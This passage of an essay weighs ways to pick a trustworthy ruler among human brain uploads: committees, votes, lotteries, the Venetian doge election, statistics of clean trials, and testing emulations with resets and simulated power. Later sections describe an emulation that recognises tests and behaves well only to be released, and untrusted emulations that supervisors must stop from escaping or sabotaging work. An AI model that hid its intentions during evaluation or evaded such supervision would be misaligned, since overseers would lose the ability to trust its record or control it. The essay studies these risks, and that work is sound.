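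It would be unfair to treat his wish as a sign of bad character. He announced it on a public forum, where critics could and did object, and a schemer would probably have kept quiet. His motives are mixed in an ordinary way. He wants to prevent AI from killing everyone, himself included, and he would like to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, which seems harmless. He would prefer more than ten uploads, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the rest could band together against any who turned out to be sociopaths. He says that if he were among the first, he would probably try to upload many more people and not become a "singleton", a single agent in control of everything.

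Even so, some of what he wants is power. Whoever sets the early rules of a society of uploads could influence it for a very long time, however good their intentions. Wyeth says he would probably fill much of the second batch with rationalists, a community interested in reasoning well that he is close to. He may sincerely think they would do the most good, but a less scrupulous person would also want to choose allies. One commenter warned that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that uploading could create larger ones than ever. Wyeth found this unconvincing as it stood, because he expects people to plan extensively before uploading becomes practical.

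Selectors could accept Wyeth as one upload among many without deciding how much of his motive is ambition. They should not make him, or any other volunteer, the sole ruler, and they should let somebody else choose the second batch. They could also ask whether he would still support the plan if it never included him. He would have good reason to be disappointed, since he might lose those ten thousand years of mathematics, but helping to build it anyway would be better evidence that he wanted the outcome than any declaration of reluctance.

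## Selection by committee, by vote and by lot

If Wyeth shouldn't choose the second batch of uploads, somebody else has to, and that person needs to be trustworthy too. Most reasons for doubting a judge apply to whoever appoints her. Helen would find a respectable argument for appointing a friend, and Daniel would appoint another believer. Having a panel vet the selectors first leads to the selectors' regress, because someone would have to choose the panel, someone else would have to choose that person, and so on.

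### Whether choosing the selectors helps

Choosing trustworthy selectors can be easier than choosing a trustworthy judge, because selectors hold power only briefly and several people can share the job. But a selector who expects to control the judge has as much to gain as the judge does, so it matters how selectors get their position.

Suppose one person in ten would use the role of selector to appoint an ally. A single selector picked at random would then do so 10% of the time. If a lottery picks five selectors who decide by majority, at least three of them have to be corrupt for an ally to be appointed, which happens about 0.9% of the time (and they would also have to agree on the ally). But if one person picks all five, a corrupt person will pick five friends, and the risk goes back up to 10%.

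A lottery partly stops the regress, because nobody has to choose the winner, but somebody still decides who can enter. *How to prevent leadership hubris* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) describes how the University of Basel used such a system from 1718, after powerful families had corrupted its appointments. The governing body decided which applicants for a professorship were qualified. If two or three were, a lottery chose between them. If there were more, the university divided its professors by lot into three groups, each group proposed one candidate by secret ballot, and a lottery chose among the three. A family could no longer secure a post by winning over most of the professors, but it could still try to influence the governing body.

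### Why large groups can still be wrong

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a result, now known as the jury theorem, that seems to favour large groups. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is right. Each voter has the same chance, p, of choosing correctly, and their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. For an odd number of voters, n, the chance is

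P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where the sum covers every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n.

If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. But if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Suppose a schemer is so charming that each selector has only a 40% chance of preferring his honest rival. A majority of 11 selectors would then choose the rival 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time.

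The theorem also fails if voters make the same mistakes. Suppose all 101 voters watch one televised debate, which gives a false impression 40% of the time, and everyone votes on that impression. The majority is then right 60% of the time, as often as one viewer. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, point out that when computers in a network elect a leader, similar machines may share a security flaw, so an attacker who exploits it could control more than half of the votes at once. Selectors who went to the same university or hold the same religion may also share flaws.

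### Five reviewers with a veto

Majority voting is also a poor way to keep dangerous people out. Suppose that each of five reviewers spots a dangerous candidate half the time and wrongly rejects a sound one 5% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If a single objection is enough to reject someone, a dangerous candidate gets past all five reviewers with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and a sound candidate with a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

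| Rule | Dangerous candidates who pass | Sound candidates who pass | A pass divides the odds of danger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| Five reviewers, one objection rejects | 3% | 77% | 25 |
| Five reviewers, two objections reject | 19% | 98% | 5.2 |
| Five reviewers, a majority rejects | 50% | 99.9% | 2.0 |

With majority voting, the five reviewers let through as many dangerous candidates as one reviewer would. The veto excludes nearly a quarter of the sound candidates, but the selectors need only one judge and can usually do without those candidates.

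If all five reviewers rely on the same misleading interview, half of the dangerous candidates pass despite the veto. In a group of 1,000 candidates, 200 of them dangerous, about 1% of those who pass would be dangerous if the reviewers made their mistakes independently, and nearly 12% if they all made the same mistakes.

Reviewers can make their errors more independent by examining different evidence and writing down their verdicts before they talk. One could interview former staff, another could go through the candidate's finances, and a third could ask what she would do about people who reject her beliefs. The reviewer who checked Daniel's finances would find only generosity, but if each reviewer has a veto, it is enough for one to ask him about unbelievers, unless all five reviewers belong to his church.

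A veto also lets a reviewer try to get an ally appointed by rejecting everyone else. The selectors can make this harder by drawing each new candidate by lot from a long list. If the list has 1,000 names, the reviewer would have to reject about 500 people, on average, before the ally was drawn, and colleagues would probably notice.

### How Venice chose its doge

The doge headed the Venetian republic for life, so every leading family had reason to want one of its own in the post. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, the Great Council, an assembly of noblemen, chose the doge by a procedure that Molinari (2018) describes in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*.

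1. Lots picked 30 council members aged 30 or over.
2. Lots reduced the 30 to 9.
3. The 9 elected 40 people, each of whom needed 7 votes.
4. Lots reduced the 40 to 12.
5. The 12 elected 25 people, each of whom needed 9 votes.
6. Lots reduced the 25 to 9.
7. The 9 elected 45 people, each of whom needed 7 votes.
8. Lots reduced the 45 to 11.
9. The 11 elected 41 people, each of whom needed 9 votes.
10. The 41 elected the doge, who needed 25 votes.

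No family could have two members on the same committee, and a nominee's relatives could not vote. Molinari (2020) says the procedure seems designed to stop a family or clique from planting its own candidate and gaining permanent control. Venice also kept the voters shut away to discourage fraud and bribery. A briber could not pay the final 41 in advance, because nobody knew who they would be until the end.

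He could try to bribe council members before the process began. Mowbray and Gollmann modelled this with a council of two factions in which nobody changes sides. The table uses their formula for a large electorate to compare Venice's method with a simple majority vote and with a random ballot, in which everyone puts a name in an urn and the first slip drawn decides the winner.

| Share of voters the briber controls | Chance he wins, simple majority | Chance he wins, Venice | Chance he wins, random ballot |
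|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 40% | 0% | 33% | 40% |
| 51% | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| 77% | 100% | 90% | 77% |

Simple majority voting is the safest method against a briber who controls less than half of the voters, but gives no protection against one who controls more. The Venetian method nearly always defeats a small conspiracy and sometimes defeats a large one. It also gave minorities some influence. With 480 voters, a faction of 138 (29%) would more often than not have forced the other side to negotiate at some stage.

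The procedure did not prevent every trick. In 1423 Francesco Foscari got 17 of the 41 votes in one ballot and 26 in the next. His supporters had allegedly been voting for a man nobody wanted, tempting others to vote for Foscari, and then all switched to him at once. He held office for 34 years, longer than any other doge.

It did not keep out every dangerous man either. Marino Faliero became doge in 1354 and within months was plotting to overthrow the republic, which had him beheaded in 1355. The selection had failed, but others could still stop him. Strict laws also limited what doges could do, and doges had to pay state expenses themselves. Voters may also have preferred older men to reduce the risk of a lifetime appointment. The 75 doges of this period served for just under seven years on average, compared with nearly 20 for English monarchs who came to the throne in the same centuries.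 An uploaded ruler would not grow old, and perhaps nobody could arrest him.

Venice was more stable than Genoa, a similar republic that more than once had to bring in an outside authority to keep order. But Molinari notes that Genoa's clans were also stronger and less willing to cooperate, so it is hard to tell how much the election procedure contributed.

The procedure may have kept any one family from taking over, but its lots shared power only among people who already had some. In 1297 Venice made it harder for new families to join the Great Council, and 70 of the 75 doges came from families that had a seat that year.

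### Whether a lottery makes leaders humbler

A lottery might also affect how the winner behaves. Someone who wins a draw knows he was lucky, so he may be less likely than the winner of a tough competition to think he is exceptional and deserves more than other people. Berger and colleagues tested this with 864 students in Zurich, in groups of six. Everyone answered 30 general-knowledge questions against the clock. In 48 groups the top scorer became leader, in another 48 a lottery chose one of the top three, and in the last 48 a lottery chose among all six.

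Each leader then divided points, worth about 11 cents each, between themselves and the others. The leader could give everyone 210 points, or take 220 and leave each of the others 190. In the two selfish options, the leader took 270 and left the others 130 each, or took 370 and left them 10 each. The researchers also asked people how many questions they thought they had got right, and counted those who guessed too high as overconfident.

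| How the group got its leader | Leaders' average score | Selfish leaders | Selfish among the overconfident | Selfish among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 15.5 | 15 of 48 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 |
| Lottery among the top three | 12.1 | 13 of 48 | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 |
| Lottery among all six | 11.8 | 14 of 48 | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 |

The experiment by Berger and colleagues gives selectors little reason to expect that a lottery among the top three will make their judge behave better. Overconfident leaders behaved much better under that method, and the researchers conclude that it reduces hubris, which they define as the abuse of power by overconfident people. But the other leaders behaved worse, and overall the lottery produced only two fewer selfish leaders out of 48 than appointing the top scorer. The researchers call the results for underconfident leaders inconclusive and leave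 them to future research. Those leaders matter to selectors too, because an underconfident judge who abuses her power does as much harm as an overconfident one.

Haslam, McGarty and colleagues (1998), in *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*, tested whether randomly chosen leaders help their groups do better by giving small groups of students a survival problem to solve. In the first experiment, with 188 students, groups with randomly chosen leaders did better than groups that had chosen theirs systematically. In the second, with 167, randomly led groups also did better than groups with no appointed leader, and their members stuck more closely to the group's decision. A third experiment confirmed that people don't expect these results. "Random" meant alphabetical order of surname, according to *When random selection of leaders enhance group performance*, a blog post by the director of a course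 on team leadership. The systematic methods were a leadership questionnaire and whatever informal method the group preferred.

Haslam and colleagues suggest that leaders who win a selection process may assert their superiority and so weaken the group's sense of being in something together. If so, the result matters most for a judge who must work with others, and hardly at all for a hypothetical one who works alone.

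Ahuja, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)easy Lies the Head That Wears the Crown*, found a similar pattern among 119 women at a Delhi college, who ranked 15 objects by their usefulness in a desert. Groups with randomly chosen leaders had an average error of 82, compared with 87 for groups led by whoever scored highest on a leadership questionnaire. But there were only 21 groups, and the analysis treats members of the same group as if they had produced separate results. The paper also reports an effect size of 0.65, but its figures imply 0.065.

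Other studies found the opposite. Ahuja and colleagues mention a 1965 experiment in which leaders chosen for their ability at the task did best and elected leaders came second. In a 2014 study by Jordi Brandts and colleagues, elected leaders improved their groups' results significantly more than randomly chosen ones did. Ability probably matters more when selectors can measure it on the task itself, which they can't do for a trusted judge.

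### Capture, competence and legitimacy

A selection procedure is captured when people with their own agenda gain control of it. A small committee is the easiest to capture if its members are known in advance, since someone can bribe or threaten each of them. Bribing an electorate one voter at a time is much harder, but a single effective campaign could mislead millions. Elections also favour people who want the role enough to campaign for it, and those people may be more dangerous than average. A lottery is hard to influence as long as the draw is honest, so anyone who wanted to capture it would try to control the list of names.

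A lottery among everyone would choose a judge of average competence, and it would choose dangerous people as often as they occur in the population. A lottery among candidates who have passed a test is much better. In the earlier example of 100 candidates and a test with a validity of 0.3, the top scorer should be about 0.75 standard deviations better than average. Someone drawn by lot from the ten highest scorers should be about 0.52 better, so the selectors lose less than a quarter of a standard deviation. But a schemer who has learned to get the top score then has only a one in ten chance of the role, instead of being certain to get it. Selectors lose less by using a lottery when the test is less valid.

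They also need other people to accept the result. An election helps because the people who will live with the judge's decisions take part, though those who voted for somebody else may still object. An expert committee asks everyone to trust its opinion, which is harder when its candidates don't share most people's views. A lottery treats everyone in the draw equally, and some institutions have used one for important posts, as the Coptic Church does when it chooses its pope from three candidates. But people may think less of a randomly chosen leader even if the method works. In the 1998 experiments, members of groups with randomly chosen leaders rated their groups as less effective, although those groups had done better.

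Mowbray and Gollmann calculate that the later rounds of the Venetian doge's election changed the odds only slightly, and suggest that the complexity was useful partly as "security theatre". A complex procedure might also reassure the public about a trusted judge, but it could lead the selectors to think they had been more careful than they were.

For an adviser, a committee with vetoes followed by a lottery would probably be good enough, especially if voters had approved the rules beforehand. If the choice turned out badly, people could stop listening to her and hold another draw. But for a permanent ruler, even a 1% risk of a bad choice may be far too high, and nobody could repeat the draw.

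### Several judges instead of one

Selectors could also appoint several judges so that a single bad choice does less damage, as Wyeth's plan for more than ten uploads would do. In the discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a commenter objects that a perfect copy of a terrible person would still be terrible. The commenter mentions a charming, almost completely amoral chief executive, and some ancestors who already had freedom of worship but left to build communities that allowed no disagreement. Wyeth relies on the other uploads to band together against such a person, as people do now, and considers the danger much smaller than that from unaligned AI.

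Appointing more judges makes it more likely that at least one of them is dangerous. If each judge independently has a 1% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one of ten is dangerous is 9.6%. Ten judges are therefore safer than one only if the others would restrain a dangerous colleague about nine times out of ten.

They might manage this if they all had similar speed and resources. *3. Uploading*, an essay on the ethics of uploads, argues that they would not stay equal for long. Uploads would have different interests, and whoever improved fastest could dominate the others. If you raised your IQ to 1,000 and someone with Stalin's morals raised his to 10,000, you would lose. The essay concludes that uploads need a legal system run by an AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest of them. That AI would have to be trustworthy, so anyone who wanted uploads to avoid building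 a trustworthy AI would still have to build one. A simpler safeguard would be to forbid upgrades and give every upload the same computing power, though somebody would still have to enforce it.

Copying causes a similar problem if the judges vote. An upload who made a hundred copies of himself could win every vote among ten judges. The essay suggests that all copies of one person share a single vote. This would stop the copies from outvoting the other judges, but they could still do a hundred times as much work as one judge outside the meeting.

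A bad majority can also band together. If six of the ten judges shared Daniel's faith, they could force the other four into his church. The selectors therefore need judges whose faults are as different as possible, just as they need reviewers with independent errors. But if power itself makes most people worse, even a varied group could go wrong together.

The commenter who warned Wyeth about large differences in power also describes how the abuse might happen. People could run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they liked to them in secret. Governments might forbid this at first, but the commenter thinks they would gradually stop protecting emulations, because democracies are stable partly because citizens could rise up, and emulations on a private server couldn't.

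Wyeth answers that nobody can predict an emulation society in this much detail. He calls the objection an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning that it holds his plan to a standard that people don't apply elsewhere. He is right that the commenter has not shown that abuse is inevitable. But the plan relies on the uploads being able to restrain one another, so its supporters need to explain what would keep the uploads roughly equal in power. Wyeth also calls preventing vast suffering a serious challenge. He thinks surveillance might be easier in a society of emulations, but the suffering could be on a much larger scale.

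Wei Dai asked why the first uploads would necessarily upload everyone else once they had power. Wyeth intends to upload many more people, but he would be only one of ten or more, and the others might find reasons to wait. Each new member would reduce the influence of the existing ones, who could always justify delay by saying that some newcomers might be dangerous, which might really be true.

The Venetian nobles had similar incentives. They limited the power of their doges well, but they also made it harder for new families to join the nobility. Selectors could fix the date and size of the second batch before creating the first, and leave the scanners and computers under other people's control. This would work only while the first uploads still needed those people.

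## Testing an emulation after it has been made

Selectors could keep testing after they have chosen and scanned someone, and give the emulation no power until it passes. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon suggests using what psychologists already know to pick candidates for emulation in advance. Tests on the finished emulation could add evidence that selectors can't get from a living candidate.

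A living candidate remembers earlier tests. If Samuel, the accountant, finds a safe open on Monday and another on Tuesday, he will start to wonder why. Selectors could save an emulated Samuel before he finds the first safe, watch what he does, then restore the saved state and try a different temptation on him without his remembering the first. In her talk, Salamon describes testing a person repeatedly this way, restarting them from the beginning each time, and then giving them a carefully limited job.

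They could also give him power that was only apparent. King Lear had to part with his kingdom to learn what his daughters were like, but a copy of Samuel in a simulated world could believe he ruled the real one and harm nobody outside it. (Whether he harmed anybody inside it would depend on how the selectors simulated his subjects.)

Copies would also allow a controlled experiment on a single person. Selectors could start two copies of Maria from the same state, put one in charge of a country and leave the other at her hospice. Any lasting difference between them would come from what happened after the split. The selectors could then take away the first copy's power to see whether having it had changed her. Bendahan and colleagues' experiment did not include this step. The selectors could repeat the experiment with Samuel to see whose conscience withstood power better.

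*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) proposes combining psychological tests and staged situations with direct observation of the emulation's software. Observation would help only if researchers could recognize disloyalty in a network of neurons, and being able to copy a brain doesn't mean they could.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the selectors draw 300 different cases at random from the kind the judge will face, and copies of Maria handle all of them acceptably. If she fails in a proportion p of such cases, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when

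p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The selectors can therefore be 95% confident that she fails less than about 1% of the time. But a 1% failure rate still means 100 failures in 10,000 decisions. People might accept that from an adviser whose opinions somebody reads before acting on them, but a ruler's 100 failures might include a decision that nobody can undo.

To bring the limit down to one failure in 10,000, the selectors would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, more than a living candidate could sit through. A copy running on a single computer at a thousand times human speed could finish 30,000 hour-long trials in 30 hours. Even then, a judge who failed once in 10,000 decisions on average would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in her first 10,000.

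An emulation that starts from the same state and faces the same case may do exactly the same thing every time, so 300 repetitions could provide no more evidence than one. The selectors have to vary the cases, and they have to stop altering the emulation before the final test. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that tests Emma, an emulation built from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Whenever Emma chooses badly, the company erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again.

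Selectors who test many adjusted versions of an emulation and pick one that passes could easily fool themselves. Suppose they try 1,000 versions, each of which fails 2% of the time. On average, about two versions would pass all 300 trials by luck, and anyone who picked one of them would wrongly conclude that it failed less than 1% of the time. Selectors can avoid this mistake by running a fresh set of trials on the chosen version, but only if they accept a bad result instead of adjusting the version again.

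### An emulation that recognises the test

The calculation assumes that the emulation will behave in the role as it did in the trials. Bradley and Saad point out that Emma might realise she is being tested and behave well to get released, as a prisoner can follow the rules without sharing the prison's aims. If she recognises every test, even a long clean record is no evidence of how she will behave afterwards.

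Running more trials helps catch a schemer who sometimes mistakes a test for a real case, but not one who waits to misbehave until he is certain he isn't being tested. A schemer who recognises 99.9% of tests and misbehaves in the rest has a 74% chance of passing 300 trials, but almost no chance of passing 30,000.

In the story, the company responds by deceiving Emma into thinking she has escaped. It could also leave her unsure, after her release, whether she was still being tested. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 apparent chances to seize power are tests, and an emulation can't tell which. If it would lose L by failing and gain G by succeeding, an attempt is worthwhile only if G is more than 999 times L. This could make a schemer behave well for a long time. But the schemer would be acting out of fear of punishment, so the selectors would learn little about its conscience. The fear may also fade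 in a ruler who has given orders for a year without anyone stopping her.

Doubt could harm an honest judge too. If Maria thinks the refugees who appeal to her are probably simulated, she may treat their case as an exercise.

### Cases the trials leave out

A random sample only tests a judge on the kinds of cases it was drawn from. Suppose 2% of her real decisions are of a kind nobody thought to include, and she gets all of them wrong. Her clean test record on the other kinds would then be compatible with about 300 failures in 10,000 decisions instead of 100. Dai's argument that people have passed tests in only a narrow range of situations is a reason to expect such cases.

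Dai has proposed, as a partial remedy, that the emulated person live in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment with other people for company, where powerful outsiders could not manipulate her. Ruth, the magistrate who became suspicious during a winter alone, would probably judge much better there than in Christiano's imaginary box.

Ideally, Dai would have an AI take its final goal from what a group of such people would conclude after long reflection. Because running that reflection would need too much computing power, he suggests giving the AI a hint that it can learn from real people in the meantime. If those people became corrupt, the AI might later be able to stop relying on them and work out what the protected group would have wanted.

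The proposal helps with testing because the selectors can use the same rooms and companions for the trials and the role, but the questions will still be new. One critic would often trust people living through a situation over idealised people reasoning about it from a safe distance. Christiano replied that the idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgement. That is a good answer for experiences they know they lack, but each new experience takes them further from the conditions of their trials. Whoever chooses the judge's companions and newspapers will also have a lot of influence over her verdicts.

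### Drift, and the use of resets

A day-long trial can't show what a mind will be like after a century. Suppose an emulation's values have a 1% chance of changing for the worse in each year it experiences. In 300 such trials, the copies would live through less than a year in total, so the selectors would have less than a 1% chance of seeing the change. Over a century in the role, which takes about five weeks at a thousand times human speed, the chance is 63%.

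The selectors could test for drift in advance by having 300 copies each live through a hundred years, or 30,000 years in total. If none of them changed for the worse, the same formula would put the chance of harmful drift over a century below about 1%, at least in that environment.

Shulman (2010) describes a method that takes fewer resources. Each copy would agree to work for a short time and then be deleted, and a fresh copy of the same saved state would take over. No copy would work long enough to drift far, but a fresh copy also couldn't learn from earlier copies' mistakes. Each copy could leave notes to help the next one learn, but those notes could include an argument that had misled the copy who wrote them.

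Resets also make an emulation more useful to whoever controls it. Shulman writes that billions of copies with the same stable values could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, and could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. A dictator could use the same tests to find people loyal to him.

Selectors who test a thousand copies of Maria learn a lot, but only about her mind. The copies share every flaw of the original, so if they all agree on a verdict, this confirms only that Maria would reach it. A stolen copy would also help a swindler. Suppose that any one sad story has a 0.1% chance of deceiving her. The swindler could try 10,000 stories on the copy, would almost certainly find one that worked, and could then tell it to the Maria in office.

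### What selectors would owe the copies

Somebody might have to live through those 30,000 years of testing. Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her and watches her constantly. It also confines her, stunts her abilities, profits from her labour and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. They think anyone who wants to test an emulation ethically has to answer all ten charges, though they don't claim that this is impossible.

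The company could save copies instead of deleting them, but it would have to look after them forever. It could also give Emma a pleasant life afterwards to make up for the tests. Bradley and Saad reply that later kindness doesn't undo a wrong, and that treating one copy well can't compensate another whom the company has deleted.

Consent looks more promising for Maria than for Emma. The company has to shape Emma's mind before she can agree to anything, so any consent comes too late and is partly the company's own work. Maria could agree before she was scanned, much as patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are getting the real drug. But her copy is the one who has to go through the test, and although the copy will remember agreeing, she may have changed her mind. The selectors could let any copy withdraw at any time, but she could use that right only if she knew she might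 be in a test.

People also disagree about whether deleting an emulation kills anyone. Shulman notes that in a 2009 survey of philosophers, over a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought she dies. Someone who takes the first view might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman adds that a soldier ready to die for her country once might be ready to do it a hundred million times, provided other copies could carry on her life. This should worry the selectors, because Daniel, the sincere zealot, would volunteer on the same grounds. If they accept only people who don't mind dying for the cause, they will get more people like him.

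The selectors cannot be sure that emulations feel nothing. Bradley and Saad think it is unreasonable, on current evidence, to be less than 1% confident that Emma's interests matter as much as an ordinary human's. Even at 1%, the century-long trials would be morally equivalent to an expected 300 years of human life spent confined and deceived.

How much testing harms the emulation depends on which role the selectors are filling. They can test an adviser by asking her questions in comfortable surroundings, with little deception. To test a ruler, they have to make her believe that she rules, and perhaps that people have betrayed her or that someone she loves has died. Bradley and Saad are sceptical of the argument that the greater good justifies such treatment, because people have used it to excuse many atrocities. The argument is strongest if the only alternative is to appoint an untested ruler,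 but the selectors could also appoint no ruler.

### If the first emulations are damaged

All this assumes that the emulation is a good copy of the person the selectors chose. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, warns that the first useful emulations might instead resemble amnesiacs with brain damage whom engineers had gradually altered to work better. Careful screening of the original person would then be of little use. A company or state that waited for a more trustworthy emulation could lose an enormous advantage to a rival that didn't wait.

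Shulman argues that untrustworthy emulations could greatly shorten the wait by helping to build better ones. Human supervisors would have to prevent them from escaping or sabotaging the project, which would slow the work. Suppose a human team would need ten years, and trusted emulations could do the work a hundred times faster, in about five weeks. If untrusted emulations did it instead, and humans then spent a year checking it, the project would take about thirteen months. That is only nine times faster than the human team, but it might be enough to keep the lead.

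The plan depends on the work being much easier to check than to do, which is probably true for some of it. If a damaged emulation designs a better way to trace neurons, people can test the method on tissue they have already mapped. But they couldn't easily check its opinion that the new Maria is as kind as the old one. Relying on that opinion would return them to the selectors' regress, with an untrustworthy selector.

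How accurate a copy has to be also depends on its job. In *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky (2016) calls a simulation adequate if using it in place of the original gives almost the same expected value. By that standard, a copy that only gave advice could be less accurate than one that commanded an army.

### Where brain emulation stands

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) distinguishes emulation from simulation. An emulation has to produce the same outputs as the original brain by reproducing its internal causes at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. By this standard, nobody is close to emulating a human. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to the connections between neurons is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and they have fully checked only 104 of its roughly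 16,000 cells. A map of an entire human brain would need at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes.

Most of the recent progress concerns flies. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly that walked, cleaned its head and ate, and announced that it had uploaded a fly. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that the underlying brain model takes its wiring and the number of contacts between neurons from a real fly, but assumes the same firing threshold for every neuron because nobody can measure each one's threshold. When researchers tested the model's predictions on living flies, some were right and some were wrong.

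The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* adds that Eon had released the brain model, which came largely from earlier published work, but not the new part, the link to the virtual body. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far.

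Such maps may leave out what selectors care about most. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion among researchers interested in uploading, one participant argues that much of what a person remembers depends on the density of receptors at each connection, which the wiring alone may not reveal. The same discussion puts the chance that proteins in the neurons' membranes will be a serious obstacle at about 70%. A model without these details might keep Maria's reflexes but lose her memories of the years at the hospice, which were the reason the selectors chose her.

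Some projects already model particular human brains, but far more coarsely. Inc. Russia reports that an international team built 6,986 personal models from brain scans, each with 90 connected regions, so each region represents nearly a billion neurons. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about whether it is useful or feasible.

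### Language models that imitate a person

Selectors could get a rough imitation of a candidate much sooner by giving a language model her writings or an interview with her. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser described how they had further trained GPT-3, an early language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Experts on Dennett picked out his real answer 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

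In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues published a larger study, with two-hour interviews of 1,052 Americans. A language model read each transcript and then answered a standard social survey as that person. The model's answers matched people's original answers 85% as well as people's own answers did when they retook the survey two weeks later. Many people give the same answers, so a score of 85% does not mean the model is close to a copy of the person. A model given only basic facts such as age and sex scored about 71% on the same scale.

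A stricter test is whether the imitations capture how people differ. In 2025 a team that included Olivier Toubia of Columbia University compared 164 outcomes for "digital twins" of this kind and the people they imitated, and found an average correlation of only about 0.2. An imitation with that correlation would predict a candidate's answers about as well as an unstructured interview predicts job performance. Newer models may do better.

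Even a perfect score on such tests would leave her character largely unknown. The models learn from what people say, so an imitation of a patient deceiver would copy how he behaves in interviews. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model trained on someone's diary, which would probably make up something plausible if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, because a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. If the selectors asked an imitation of Samuel what he would do alone with the town's money, it would also have to make up the answer, since neither his interviews nor his accounts contain it.
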